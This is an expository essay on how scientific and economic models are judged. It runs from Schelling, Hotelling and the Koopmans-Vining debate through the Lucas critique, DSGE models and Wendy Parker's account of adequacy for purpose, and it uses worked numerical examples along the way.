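Reiss objected that economists' judgements of what is credible depend heavily on the theories they already prefer. But Sugden requires more than that a model seem natural to economists. Its assumptions must also "cohere with what is known about causal processes in the real world" (quoted in University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*). The model must therefore be faithful to how people and markets generally work, though not to any particular city.

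Even an experienced modeller's intuition about a model can be wrong. After trying Schelling's model on a computer, Sugden wrote that segregation develops unless people are completely indifferent to their neighbours' colour. This can't be right for very weak preferences. Suppose each person has eight neighbours and wants at least one of them to be the same colour. In a random mixture of two equal groups, the chance that all eight are the other colour is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. Hardly anyone will want to move, so the city will stay mixed.

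### The feeling of having explained something

The philosophers of science Anna Alexandrova and Robert Northcott reject the belief that economic models explain. In *It's Just a Feeling*, they discuss Reiss's main example, a model that Harold Hotelling published in 1929. Two shops stand on a straight street with customers spread evenly along it. If prices are fixed, each customer goes to the nearer shop, so each shopkeeper gains customers by moving towards the other, and the shops end up side by side in the middle. Many people feel that this explains why rival shops cluster and why competing political parties resemble each other.

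In Hotelling's full version, the shops also set their prices, and he assumed that the cost of a trip rises in proportion to its length. If the cost instead rises with the square of the length, the shops move to opposite ends of the street. Few people convinced by the original explanation would have expected it to depend on this assumption. Alexandrova and Northcott conclude that we understand the result less well than we think. In their view, a model that makes an outcome less surprising can produce an "aha" feeling without identifying what caused the outcome, and training in economics makes such feelings more common.

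Alexandrova and Northcott give more weight to auction design, where mistakes are costly and easy to see. Models implied that an open auction, in which bidders can see one another's bids, helps the items go to the bidders who value them most. But the models did not allow for items that are worth more together than apart, as two neighbouring radio licences may be to a phone company, and this complication had many interacting effects. The designers succeeded by testing hypotheses in experiments. Alexandrova and Northcott credit the explanation to those hypotheses and credit the models only with suggesting them.

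On this account, a model is bad if it never leads to a hypothesis that survives testing. Fidelity matters again when the hypothesis is tested, because the hypothesis has to identify a real cause even if the model didn't.

Alexandrova and Northcott seem right about particular events. Schelling used no evidence from Chicago, so his model can't by itself explain why Chicago is segregated. But Mäki argues that a correct account of how something could happen already explains something, because we learn from it about how the world works. Schelling's model does answer the general question of how a group can become more segregated than any of its members wants. The dinner guests did this in four moves, and we don't need to believe anything false to accept that they could. The paradox is much weaker once we specify what a model is supposed to explain.

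### When a falsehood helps

Some philosophers think that false assumptions can contribute to understanding, and don't merely need excusing. In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods". She compares models to samples, such as the cards that show customers the colour of a paint. The card is the same colour as the paint and draws attention to that colour, and it doesn't matter that the card is small and dry. The ideal gas model, in which molecules take up no space and don't attract each other, similarly draws attention to the link between pressure and the motion of molecules, which is harder to see in a real gas. Elgin's comparison also indicates that a model is bad if its target lacks the feature it highlights, just as a card of the wrong shade is a bad sample however clearly it displays its colour.

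Michael Strevens is more exact about which falsehoods help. According to Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. Physicists often derive the law by supposing that the molecules never collide with one another. They actually collide constantly, but in a thin gas this makes no difference to the law. In *Depth* (2008), Strevens argues that pretending there are no collisions is a way of telling informed readers that collisions don't matter here. If a physicist didn't mention them, readers would wonder whether she had forgotten them. Strevens therefore requires complete fidelity about everything that makes a difference to the result. By his standard, Hotelling's assumption about travel costs is a mistake if real costs rise more steeply, because changing it reverses the result.

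Angela Potochnik thinks scientists need more freedom than this. In *Idealization and the Aim of Science* (2017), she argues that they often misrepresent causes that do matter, because the world is complicated and they are interested in one causal pattern at a time. A causal pattern is a regular way one thing depends on another, which holds within some range and has exceptions. Volterra, for example, could ignore crowding among the prey because he was interested in the effect of fishing. A biologist studying disease in the same fish might include crowding and ignore fishing.

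Potochnik concludes that science aims at understanding rather than truth. But the pattern a model describes still has to exist in the system being modeled. If heavier fishing didn't reduce predators relative to prey in the Adriatic, Volterra's model would not help anyone understand what happened there.

Nancy Cartwright's work suggests that economists' situation is less unusual than Reiss's paradox implies. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), she argued that the exact laws of physics hold only in models. For example, two electrically charged bodies don't move as the law of gravity alone implies, because an electrical force also acts on them. In a later book she borrowed the philosopher Otto Neurath's example of a banknote blown across a city square by the wind. Physicists have no model that will predict where it lands.

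If Cartwright is right, having false models is not a special fault of economics. Alexandrova and Northcott accept that physicists also refer to things that don't exist, such as frictionless planes, but reply that physicists' successful predictions justify this. Cartwright also thought that not every convenient story counts as an explanation. She doubted that fundamental laws are literally true, but she believed in causes and held that accepting a causal explanation requires accepting that the cause exists.

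### Caricatures, fables and analogies

Economists tend to describe their own models in more relaxed terms. In 1978 the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Hal Varian compared many of them to caricatures. Sugden quotes their view that such models aim "to distort reality in a way that illuminates certain aspects of that reality". A cartoonist may double the length of a politician's nose, but the drawing is unrecognisable if the politician's nose is short. Gibbard and Varian also wanted a model's conclusions to hold when the exaggeration changed. Both conditions concern fidelity, since the exaggerated feature has to be real and the conclusion mustn't come from the distortion.

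The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein calls models fables. A fable is set in a world that never existed, but readers may recognise something from their own lives in it. Racing a hare against a tortoise would not refute the fable about them. Rubinstein doesn't expect models to supply forecasts or advice, which is a more modest view than most of his colleagues hold. His comparison protects a model from refutation only as long as nobody acts on it. Fables can offer conflicting lessons, such as to be patient or to act fast, so a reader who wants to know which to follow needs facts about her own situation.

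*Economic Models as Analogies* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2013) treats a model as a "theoretical case" that economists can use alongside data and experiments. An economist with a new problem looks for similar cases, as a doctor might recall earlier patients, except that some of the economist's cases are imaginary. *Why economics is case-based*, a post on the blog The Incidental Economist that praises the paper, quotes the paper's claim that on this approach "models cannot be wrong" if the mathematics is correct.

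This is true in the same sense that an accurately recorded patient history can't be wrong. But a doctor can still compare her new patient with the wrong case. The risk of error now lies in judging the model similar to the problem, which requires deciding which similarities matter, as the ecologists did when they compared their models of the lake.

In *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022) also explain why disputes about a model can be so hard to settle. They compare an economic model to an architect's model of a town square, which might be built to show what the square looks like now, to propose a new design, or to check that the buildings would fit. Nobody can tell which by looking at it. Economists often have a purpose like the last one. They prove that some behaviour is compatible with their standard assumptions, without believing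 that it actually arises that way.

Schelling's model works very well as a test of consistency, since it proves that mild preferences are compatible with sharp segregation. A model used only for this purpose needs correct mathematics and little else. However, Gilboa and colleagues say that economists in practice also expect its assumptions to be plausible, which brings their account close to Sugden's.

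It is a mistake to defend a model as a test of consistency and then use it as a description, which is part of the finance economist Paul Pfleiderer's complaint about models used in policy. A city council would make this mistake if it cited Schelling's model to show that its housing rules had not caused segregation. The model shows that segregation could have arisen without such rules, but the council would need evidence about its own city to show that it did.

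## Predicting what happens when policy changes

Even with good evidence about a city's past, the council might not be able to predict what would happen if it changed its housing rules. People may successfully forecast one quantity from another for decades, then find that the relation fails as soon as somebody acts on it. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo explained why in 1944.

### Haavelmo's car

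Haavelmo imagined a series of speed tests with a car on a flat, dry road. The tester would soon know very accurately how speed depends on the throttle, and he could use this to drive at any speed he liked. But he would have learned nothing about how the car works, and his rule could break down whenever one of its parts changed. Haavelmo said such a relation has little autonomy, because it holds only as long as many other relations hold too. The laws of friction and heat have much more autonomy, because each describes one part of the mechanism and holds whatever happens in the rest.

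Suppose the engine pushes with 40 newtons of force for each per cent of throttle, and the air and tyres resist with 20 newtons for each kilometre an hour. (Real air resistance rises faster than this, but a straight line keeps the sums simple.) The car settles at the speed where the two forces balance:

40θ = 20v, so v = 2θ,

where θ is the throttle in per cent and v is the speed in kilometres an hour. Half throttle gives 100 kilometres an hour. On a hill that adds 600 newtons of resistance, half throttle gives only 70. If the engine wears out and loses a quarter of its push, half throttle on the flat gives 75. A mechanic who knows the engine relation and the resistance relation can work out both answers, because each change affects only one of them. The tester's rule combines the two relations, so it fails in both cases. Haavelmo called a combined rule of this kind confluent.

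Haavelmo also defined autonomy more formally, using a list of all the structures an economy might plausibly have. Each structure is a complete set of relations describing behaviour, technology and law, and a relation is more autonomous if it holds in more of them. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on which changes the economist thinks possible. Haavelmo believed that economists have to pick out the autonomous relations by knowing something about the world and making good guesses, and that mathematics can't do it for them.

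A relation with little autonomy can still have an excellent record if nothing has happened to upset it. Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence, the effect it would have if it changed, from its factual influence, the effect it had in a particular set of data. Hills have a large potential influence on a car's speed but no factual influence in tests on a flat road, so a tester who kept only the factors that mattered in his data would leave hills out.

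This qualifies the finding that a model can predict better without one of the true causes. The lake model predicted better without ice-free days, but it overstated the effect of food, because warm years brought both more food and more ice-free days. If wardens start feeding the fish, extra food will no longer come with extra ice-free days, and the stock will rise by less than the model predicts.

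### Measurement without theory

Three years after Haavelmo's essay, economists in the United States argued over how much they could learn from data without a theory of this kind. Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell of the National Bureau of Economic Research had published *Measuring Business Cycles* in 1946. They dated the peaks and troughs of many economic series, divided each cycle into nine stages, and calculated how long the cycles lasted, how far each series rose and fell, and which series moved first. They wanted to observe business cycles as closely as they could before trying again to explain them.

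In *Measurement Without Theory*, Koopmans (1947) compared Burns and Mitchell's *Measuring Business Cycles* to the work of Kepler, who described the orbits of the planets before Newton explained them. He meant this partly as praise, but he doubted that economists could wait for a Newton of their own. Newton could also draw on Galileo's experiments, and nobody can experiment on a whole economy just to establish a scientific truth. On the other hand, economists know a good deal about why people buy, sell and invest, whereas Kepler knew very little about why matter moves.

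Koopmans argued that Burns and Mitchell needed theory even to decide what to measure. When they looked for long-term changes in the business cycle, they relied on seven series, including pig iron production, orders for railway freight cars and the interest rate on call money (loans to stockbrokers). They justified this choice in only a few lines. Koopmans objected that wide swings in the call money rate may be unimportant if total employment is fairly stable.

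His main argument concerned policy. A regularity in economic data usually results from several kinds of behaviour, and the data alone don't show how much each contributes. Suppose that in an ordinary week customers will buy 100 − 10p boxes of strawberries at a price of p pounds, and growers will supply 20 + 10p. The two amounts are equal at £4, where 60 boxes are sold. In a hot week customers want 60 more boxes at any price and growers will supply 20 more, so the price rises to £6 and sales rise to 100.

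Someone who records prices and sales will find that sales rise by 20 boxes for every extra pound on the price. This rule forecasts well, since the market sells 100 boxes whenever the price is £6. But if the council fixes the price at £6 in an ordinary week, customers will buy 40 boxes, not the 100 that the rule implies. To predict this, the council needs to know how customers respond to price, which is only one of the two relations behind the rule.

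Koopmans concluded that a regularity whose sources nobody has traced is "an instrument of unknown reliability". One kind of behaviour may be fairly stable, but assuming that a whole system of behaviour, technology and law will stay the same is much riskier, and a new policy may change that system abruptly. A close fit is not reassuring either, because, as Koopmans pointed out in 1941, economic series are so closely related that anyone can fit one of them well by picking a few others.

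Koopmans's last argument was statistical. Burns and Mitchell had found only mild traces of long-term change in the cycle, almost hidden by apparently random differences between cycles. Koopmans suspected that this was partly because of how they measured cycles. If a cycle is the accumulated effect of many small shocks, researchers can learn little from its length and height about the behaviour that produced it, and averaging over a few cycles discards much of the information in the monthly figures. To recover that information, they have to make assumptions about how the shocks enter the economy. Koopmans admitted that these assumptions often can't be tested with the same data, and that the results are only as good as the assumptions.

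### Vining's reply

Mitchell was ill and died in October 1948, so Rutledge Vining, a junior member of the National Bureau's research staff, replied to Koopmans in 1949. According to Fucidji and Neris, in *Another look at Wesley C. Mitchell’s Economic Methodology*, Vining argued that Koopmans had confused finding hypotheses with testing them. In Vining's view, Burns and Mitchell were exploring a subject that economists had barely begun to describe, and sophisticated methods of estimation would only get in the way at that stage. He also doubted that usefulness for policy was a good test of such work.

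Vining also disagreed with Koopmans about what there was to explain. Koopmans wanted to start from the decisions of consumers and firms, but Vining thought the economy as a whole might have "behavior characteristics of its own" that nobody could deduce from the behaviour of individuals. If so, a researcher who looked only for the effects of individual motives could miss them. Koopmans answered that economists are lucky to be "molecules" of economic life themselves, and can learn about the others by asking them.

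Vining and Koopmans disagreed about what data could show without a structural model, one whose relations are meant to stay the same when policy changes. Vining thought data could reveal the economy's regularities and suggest which ideas were worth testing. Koopmans agreed that data could reveal regularities, but thought they could not show which ones would survive a change of policy. The strawberry market supports Koopmans, because the council could not have predicted that it would sell only 40 boxes, however much more data of the same kind it collected.

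But Vining had a strong reply. He asked for evidence that the relations Koopmans preferred were any more stable. Koopmans and his colleagues at the Cowles Commission, a research institute in Chicago, assumed that equations describing consumers and firms would hold when other things changed, but they had few results to support this. In September 1947 Friedman privately predicted that their experiment would fail. Fucidji and Neris, who are sympathetic to Mitchell, cite the historian Philip Mirowski's view that the Cowles researchers lost interest in empirical work after the controversy and concentrated on theory. They also object that Mitchell was less hostile to theory than the title of Koopmans's review suggests, since he had studied nine theories of the business cycle before choosing what to measure. This partly answers the complaint about the seven series, but not the argument about policy.

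### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s governments were using large statistical models of the economy to choose policies. These models implied that a country could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting more inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that simulations with such models could provide no useful information about a new policy's effects.

One of his examples is an economy in which sellers see the price of their own product immediately but learn about prices in general only later. A baker who can charge more for bread doesn't know whether people want more bread or whether all prices are rising. She bakes a little more in case people want more bread. Output therefore rises only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose that

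output above normal = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with output in per cent, and that everyone expects inflation of 2 per cent because that is what it has averaged. In a year when inflation happens to be 3 per cent, output is half a point above normal, and at 1 per cent it is half a point below. An economist who has figures for inflation and output, but not for expectations, will find that

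output above normal = 0.5 × inflation − 1.

This fits the past perfectly. It also seems to imply that the government could keep output 2 points above normal permanently by holding inflation at 6 per cent.

| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Output above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| First year of higher inflation | 6% | 2% | +2 |
| Once people expect 6% | 6% | 6% | 0 |
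| First year back at 2% | 2% | 6% | −2 |

The gain disappears once people expect 6 per cent inflation, and the government then has to accept a loss to return to 2 per cent. The economist's equation went wrong because the 1 in it was really half of expected inflation, and it became 3 when expected inflation rose to 6 per cent. The earlier data could not have revealed this, because expected inflation had never moved. In Haavelmo's terms, expected inflation had a potential influence but no factual one.

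The 0.5 can change as well. In Lucas's model it depends on how much of the variation in the baker's price comes from changes in the demand for bread and how much from surprises in the general price level. If these contribute equally, and she would raise output by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the relative price of bread, the figure is

1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5.

If an erratic policy makes surprises in the general price level three times as large, their variance becomes nine times as large. The baker now has good reason to think that any rise in her price is just inflation, and the figure falls to

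1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1.

A government that often tries to surprise people therefore gets less and less from each surprise.

How much this matters depends on how fast people learn. If each year they close half the gap between the inflation they expect and the inflation they get, output is 2 points above normal in the first year, then 1, then a half, and the gains add up to 4 points as they fade. That is worth having, though returning inflation to 2 per cent would lose as much output. But the government can't rely on this pace of learning either, because people might adjust immediately if it announced its plan, or not for years if it changed policy without saying so.

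### A tax credit that firms expect to end

Lucas made the same argument about a tax credit for investment, where the effect is large. Suppose a machine costs £100 and loses 15 per cent of its value each year, and a firm pays 14 per cent a year to finance it. If we ignore other taxes, owning the machine for a year costs the firm £29, which is the £114 it pays for the machine and financing minus the £85 the machine is worth at the end.

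Now suppose the government pays 10 per cent of the price of new machines. The firm pays £90, or £102.60 including the cost of the money. If the credit is permanent, it lowers the value of the firm's used machine, because buyers can get a new one at a discount. The machine is then worth £76.50 at the end of the year, so owning it has cost £26.10. If the credit ends after a year, the used machine is worth the full £85, and owning it has cost only £17.60.

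| What firms expect | Yearly cost without the credit | Yearly cost with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once introduced, the credit is permanent | £29.00 | £26.10 | £2.90 |
| It lasts a year and returns after about five | £30.70 | £17.60 | £13.10 |
| It comes and goes every other year | £37.50 | £17.60 | £19.90 |

The cost without the credit rises down the table because firms that expect a discount next year also expect the machine they buy today to lose value when the discount arrives. In Lucas's model a firm's investment depends on this yearly cost, so the same 10 per cent credit has about four and a half times as large an effect in the second row as in the first, and nearly seven times as large in the third. Lucas was examining Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson's study of an American credit introduced in 1962, which had in effect assumed that firms thought the credit permanent. Neither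 the size of a credit nor the past behaviour of firms that faced a different pattern of taxes determines the credit's effect.

Lucas called the success of forecasters using these models unquestioned, but he noted that they achieved it by re-estimating their equations frequently, making little use of figures from before 1947, and adjusting an equation's constant term when the equation's forecasts had been wrong in the same direction for several quarters. These corrections work well for forecasting the next few months, but they don't show what will happen under a policy nobody has tried. A government considering such a policy is like the buyer in Hausman's used-car argument, who needs to know how the car will run in conditions that the road test did not cover.

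In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. In a later paper with Thomas Sargent, Lucas called Keynesian economists' predictions for this period "wildly incorrect". Keynesian economists accepted that their forecasts had failed, but when they tested whether policy changes had altered people's behaviour, they generally concluded that something else explained the failure. The rise in oil prices is an obvious candidate. The failed forecasts therefore don't prove that Lucas had found the cause, although his argument that forecasts can fail because policy changes alter behaviour doesn't depend on the 1970s.

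Lucas's own approach has a related weakness. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon applied Lucas's critique to the method that he and Sargent recommended. That method compares economies in which everyone knows the policy rule and expects it to last. But if governments sometimes change their rules, sensible people will allow for that. An economist can work out what an economy would be like if inflation had always been 6 per cent, but this is not a forecast of what will happen next year if the government abandons 2 per cent.

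### An artificial economy

Lucas thought that insisting on realism makes models less useful, even though the Lucas critique faults economists for misrepresenting how people form expectations. In *Methods and Problems in Business Cycle Theory* (1980), he wrote that a theory is a set of instructions for building "a mechanical, imitation economy", not a collection of assertions about the actual economy. Economists can use the imitation to try out policies that would be too expensive to try on real people. In his view, any model clear enough to answer their questions will be obviously unreal.

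The baker fits this description. No real baker calculates variances, and no real economy consists of many separate markets that all sell the same good, as Lucas's model economy does. But Lucas required the people in a model to respond to a new policy as real people would. This fidelity is selective, like that of the Underground diagram.

It is hard to tell whether a model can correctly predict what happens when policy changes. Lucas proposed testing the artificial economy on questions with known answers. The more of these it got right, the more we could trust it on harder questions. But the equation that predicted 2 extra points of output also got every question about the past right. To prefer his own model, Lucas needed a further reason to think that its basic elements, people's tastes and the available technology, stay the same when policy changes. That is a claim about the real economy,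 even if the rest of the model is artificial.

### Marschak's maxim

In *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953), Jacob Marschak used the example of a tax on a monopolist's product to argue that what we need to know about an economy's structure depends on the decision we have to make. James Heckman later gave the name "Marschak's maxim" to the principle that economists should identify only as much of the structure as the policy question requires.

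Suppose the council has taxed the workshop's chairs at £4 each in some years and £12 in others, and the owner sold 28 chairs a week at the lower rate and 24 at the higher one. If nothing else has changed, the council can expect sales of about 26 a week at £8. To predict this, it doesn't need to know what the chairs cost to make, how customers respond to the price, or whether the owner understands marginal cost.

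If there has never been a tax on chairs, the council needs to know all three. With a tax of £10 a chair, an owner who maximises her profit would raise her price from £70 to £75 and sell 25 chairs a week. An owner who adds 40 per cent to her full cost would charge £84 and sell 16. The council would collect £250 a week from the first owner and £160 from the second, but it can't tell from its records which to expect, because both charged £70 before the tax.

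The maxim partly answers both Lucas and Koopmans. A relation with little autonomy is good enough for a policy that resembles past ones, provided people respond to it as they did before. The maxim is also a reason not to add structure for its own sake, because each additional relation could be wrong.

### How structural models have done

The economist Christopher Sims thought macroeconomists had already got too much of the structure wrong. To separate relations such as supply and demand, a modeller has to assume that some factors affect one and not the other. In *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980), Sims called many of these assumptions "incredible", because modellers made them to get an answer and not because anybody believed them. He proposed predicting each variable from the past values of all of them, with as few such assumptions as possible. He later added that most policy changes are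 not new regimes. A central bank that raises interest rates by a quarter of a point has usually done so many times before, and people have taken the possibility into account.

Other economists tried to build what Lucas had asked for by developing dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which represent a whole economy as the result of decisions by households and firms that look ahead and do the best they can for themselves. A typical one includes a central bank that follows a rule, and random shocks to variables such as productivity and spending. In 2007, Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published an influential version for the United States that uses seven kinds of shock to account for seven economic series. Many central banks adopted similar models.

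DSGE models forecast about as well as their rivals, but the rivals can forecast poorly too. Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak tested one in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (2010), using data from the calm years before the financial crisis. It forecast inflation and growth very poorly, and so did statistical models and professional forecasters using their judgement. In 2013 Gürkaynak and two colleagues found that no type of model was best overall. For output growth, simple equations based on past values were usually more accurate than the DSGE model over short periods and less accurate over long ones. The reverse was true for inflation.

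Edge and Gürkaynak also explained why these tests provide so little evidence about which model is right. Suppose a central bank wants inflation of 2 per cent and offsets every deviation it can foresee. The only deviations left are those nobody foresaw, so even a perfect model can do no better than forecast 2 per cent every year. A hopeless model that always forecasts 2 per cent will do just as well. Better policy therefore makes it harder to learn about the mechanism from the results, which is a serious problem for anyone who judges models by their predictions alone.

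The financial crisis of 2008 was a more demanding test. Banks and borrowing played little or no role in most of the DSGE models that central banks were using. Financial trouble had seldom done much damage in the data used to estimate those models, so the data gave little sign that the omission mattered. Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide later showed that a version with credit problems, built from parts available before the crisis, would have predicted a sharp recession and only a modest fall in inflation once financial stress jumped in late 2008. This supports the approach, although they ran the test after the crisis had shown which parts to include.

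Economists have also tested directly whether the supposedly fixed parts of these models stay fixed. Many DSGE models assume for convenience that a constant share of firms can change their prices in each quarter, but firms will surely change their prices more often if inflation is 50 per cent than if it is 2. In 2007, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez let the price-setting parameters vary over time and found that they moved with inflation. A few years earlier, Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer had reported that some models with forward-looking households and firms were less stable than simpler ones that ignored expectations. So a model can meet Lucas's demand for optimising households and firms and still be open to his critique, which is why Vining was right to ask for evidence of stability.

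Paul Romer, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on growth, made a much angrier attack in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016), arguing that the field had gone backwards for more than three decades. He said its models attributed booms and slumps to imaginary forces that no one's actions could influence, and he compared these forces to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. He thought the early 1980s plainly showed that monetary policy matters, because a deep recession followed when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised interest rates sharply. He also argued that modellers' assumptions about cause and effect were no more credible than those of the early 1970s and were harder to see.

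Romer was too sweeping about monetary policy, since the models central banks use generally do allow it to affect output. His complaint about hidden assumptions is better, and it resembles Sims's criticism of an earlier generation of models. Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Mathias Trabandt replied to critics of DSGE models in 2018 that governments can't experiment on real economies, so they have to work through the effects of a policy in some model. That is true, but it doesn't show that they should use a DSGE model.

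Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thought both sides were using one kind of model for too many purposes. In 2016 he called DSGE models seriously flawed but improvable, and in *On the Future of Macroeconomic Models* (2018) he divided macroeconomic models into five types by purpose.

| Type | Purpose | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | To make a deep theoretical point, as Samuelson's overlapping-generations model does | The insight |
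| DSGE | To explore how particular imperfections, such as slow-moving prices, affect an economy | A consistent theory that bears some relation to the facts |
| Policy | To estimate the effects of actual policies | Fitting the data, with looser theory where necessary |
| Toy | To give a quick first answer, or to teach | Simplicity |
| Forecasting | To forecast | Accurate forecasts |

The Lucas critique applies most strongly to Blanchard's policy models, because their builders accept relations that fit the data without deriving them from people's decisions. FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy, is of this type. By Marschak's maxim, the Fed can reasonably use it to estimate the effect of another quarter-point rise in interest rates, but would have much less reason to trust its relations when estimating the effect of raising the inflation target from 2 per cent to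 6.

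## Judging a model by its purpose and its user

Blanchard sorted macroeconomic models by purpose. Parker adds that whether a model suits its purpose also depends on who uses it, how, and in what conditions. She starts from a 1994 article in *Science*, in which Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz warned against trusting computer simulations too much. They argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, and that even an impressive record doesn't guarantee future success. But they accepted that a good fit with observations partly confirms a model.

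Parker thinks this concession is misleading. Scientists usually know from the start that some of a model's assumptions are false, so it makes little sense to ask whether the data confirm the model. People who believe that a model as a whole has passed a test may also trust results that the test didn't cover. She would test only whether the model is adequate for a stated purpose.

### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

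Parker defines adequacy in two ways. In the weaker sense, a model is adequate for a purpose in a particular instance if using it in that instance achieves the purpose. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate in that instance, even if she would often go wrong when using it to explain other changes in the climate. This definition also counts success by luck, such as reading the correct time from a stopped clock.

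In the stronger sense, a model is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve their purpose. Parker's example is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level along a coast when a hurricane is near. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to predict whether the water will exceed a dangerous level at certain places in the next 48 hours. The model is adequate if their predictions are nearly always right when they follow their usual method in their usual conditions, which include a climate like today's and computers that have power. How often they need to be right depends on how serious a mistake would be.

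Someone choosing a model needs the stronger kind of adequacy, which is reliability across a wide range of cases, because nobody can know whether a model will succeed in a single case until the result is in. Parker doubts that a model could be that reliable by luck. The surge model probably works partly because it is accurate enough about the processes that drive the water. So although Parker judges a model by whether it does its job, a model can often do its job because it represents its subject faithfully.

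A model is either adequate for a purpose or not, but it can be more or less fit for that purpose. Suppose a school wants to teach geography, and one model of the earth almost always raises a class's marks by at least 5 points while another raises them by at least 10. If 5 points is enough, both models are adequate, and the second is fitter.

A model can be judged by its purpose only if that purpose is clear. "To explain how a drug works" could mean several things, depending on what counts as an explanation. A purpose can also specify how it must be achieved. For example, the purpose might be to predict an event correctly by taking account of its main causes. A realist can therefore accept Parker's standard and make fidelity part of the purpose.

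### Five things that have to suit one another

A similarity score like Weisberg's compares a model only with its target. Parker thinks a model has to suit a combination of five things: the target, the user, the method, the background circumstances and the goal. A model that represents its target very well can still fail because it doesn't suit one of the other four.

A physical model for a classroom may be so sensitive that vibrations in the building disturb it. A set of equations may be extremely accurate but so complicated that people can't find the explanation they want in it.

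A model can also fail because of the data its users feed into it. Suppose an idealisation in a flood model doubles any error in the starting water level, and the forecasters need an answer to within 6 centimetres. If they can measure the starting level only to within 5 centimetres, the forecast may be off by 10. With a gauge accurate to 2 centimetres, the same model is good enough. We therefore can't tell whether the idealisation is harmless until we know which gauge they have.

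The Dutch government's detailed National Water Model may be poorly matched to its users. Mens (2021) reports that developers have often updated it to meet new requirements, and that stakeholders increasingly see it as "too slow and too complex". Even with more detail, it was still unclear whether the model was fit for purpose.

Very different models can also suit the same purpose. To test whether a new drug relieves symptoms better than an old one, one scientist might give both to mice, and another might simulate how the drugs bind to molecules in the body. The mice are useful because they share some biology with humans and are easy to keep in a laboratory. The simulation has neither advantage, but it may give the right answer too.

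### Testing a model of the Rhine delta

Parker's main example is a much simpler model of water in the Dutch Rhine delta, which Haasnoot, van Deursen and colleagues built in *Fit for purpose?* (2014). The government wanted to protect the delta from floods and keep it supplied with fresh water until the end of the century, without knowing how the climate would change. The model's narrower purpose was to screen and rank "pathways", which are sequences of policies, such as raising some dikes now and storing more water later.

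The planners had five years to explore their options, so the model had to be fast. Trying 100 pathways under 50 possible climates, for example, would take 5,000 runs. At an hour each, the runs would take about seven months, and a planner who wanted to change a pathway would have to wait for another batch. At a minute each, they would take three and a half days. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore simplified the physics and left the details to a more complex model, which the planners could run afterwards on the most promising pathways.

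The most convincing way to test a model is to use it for its purpose and see what happens. An engineer who uses a model to predict the output of wind turbines can compare a sample of its forecasts with the electricity the turbines produce. Even here the sample has to be fairly large, because a model that fails one time in ten has a 12 per cent chance of getting 20 forecasts in a row right.

Nobody could test the delta model this way. The planners would have had to wait until 2100, and by then they would have seen at most one of the climates and one of the pathways. To check a ranking, they would also need to know what would have happened under the others. The planners therefore had to rely on several kinds of indirect evidence.

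The researchers looked first at how the model was built. It included the variables that matter for floods and droughts, ran quickly, and was easy to understand and change, so they could use it to explore policies with the people affected. The way a model is built can also rule it out. Parker mentions climate models that treat the ocean as a motionless slab and so can't show how ocean currents will change.

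Haasnoot and colleagues then tested parts of the model on past years, using yes-or-no questions that reflected the accuracy they needed. For example, they asked whether the water-distribution part correctly showed when certain lakes had passed the level at which serious damage begins. A model can be several centimetres out and still pass this test, unless the real level was close to the threshold. They also compared the model's results with those of more complex models. Finally, they changed features such as the dikes and asked whether experts and stakeholders found the resulting reduction in flood damage plausible.

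The model passed, and its builders concluded that it was fit for screening and ranking. Parker points out that they didn't explain why passing these tests was enough. The plausibility test is the weakest, because experts may be wrong in the same ways as the model, and because they learn little from a model that only confirms what they expect. But ranking is easier than forecasting. If the model overstates flood damage by 20 per cent under every pathway, it will still rank the pathways correctly.

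In an accurate representation, every part should fit the data. But a model can also be adequate because large errors in two of its parts cancel out, and then a bad fit in one of them doesn't count against the model. An evaluator therefore needs some idea of why the whole model works before she can say how well a part should perform. She also can't assume that the model will work equally well for other users. Forecasters who start with less information, for instance, will get worse forecasts from the same weather model.

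### Objections to Parker's standard

The philosopher Joel Katzav thinks adequacy for purpose is too demanding a standard for climate models. Nobody can show that a model will predict the next century's warming to within a stated margin, so we may never be able to judge whether it is adequate for that purpose. In 2014 he proposed asking only whether the models' results describe real possibilities. A real possibility is, roughly, something we have no good reason to think impossible.

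Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is also a purpose, and that Katzav has chosen an easier one. She recommends switching to an easier purpose, as he does, whenever evaluators can't tell whether a model is adequate for their original one. But the easier purpose may be less useful. Planners who learn that the sea might rise by 30 centimetres or by 2 metres don't know how high to build a dike. They can still look for a policy that works tolerably in both cases, such as a low dike on foundations wide enough to support a higher one. Parker's reply is fair as long as evaluators who switch to an easier purpose tell the people who will use the results.

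Another objection is that the standard counts other people's failures against the model. If a superb model gives bad answers because its user is confused, the fault seems to lie with the user. Parker answers that she would call the model inadequate only for that user in those conditions, and that the best remedy may be to train the user. Scientists often have to work with imperfect methods, so they need to know whether a model will be adequate when used with those methods.

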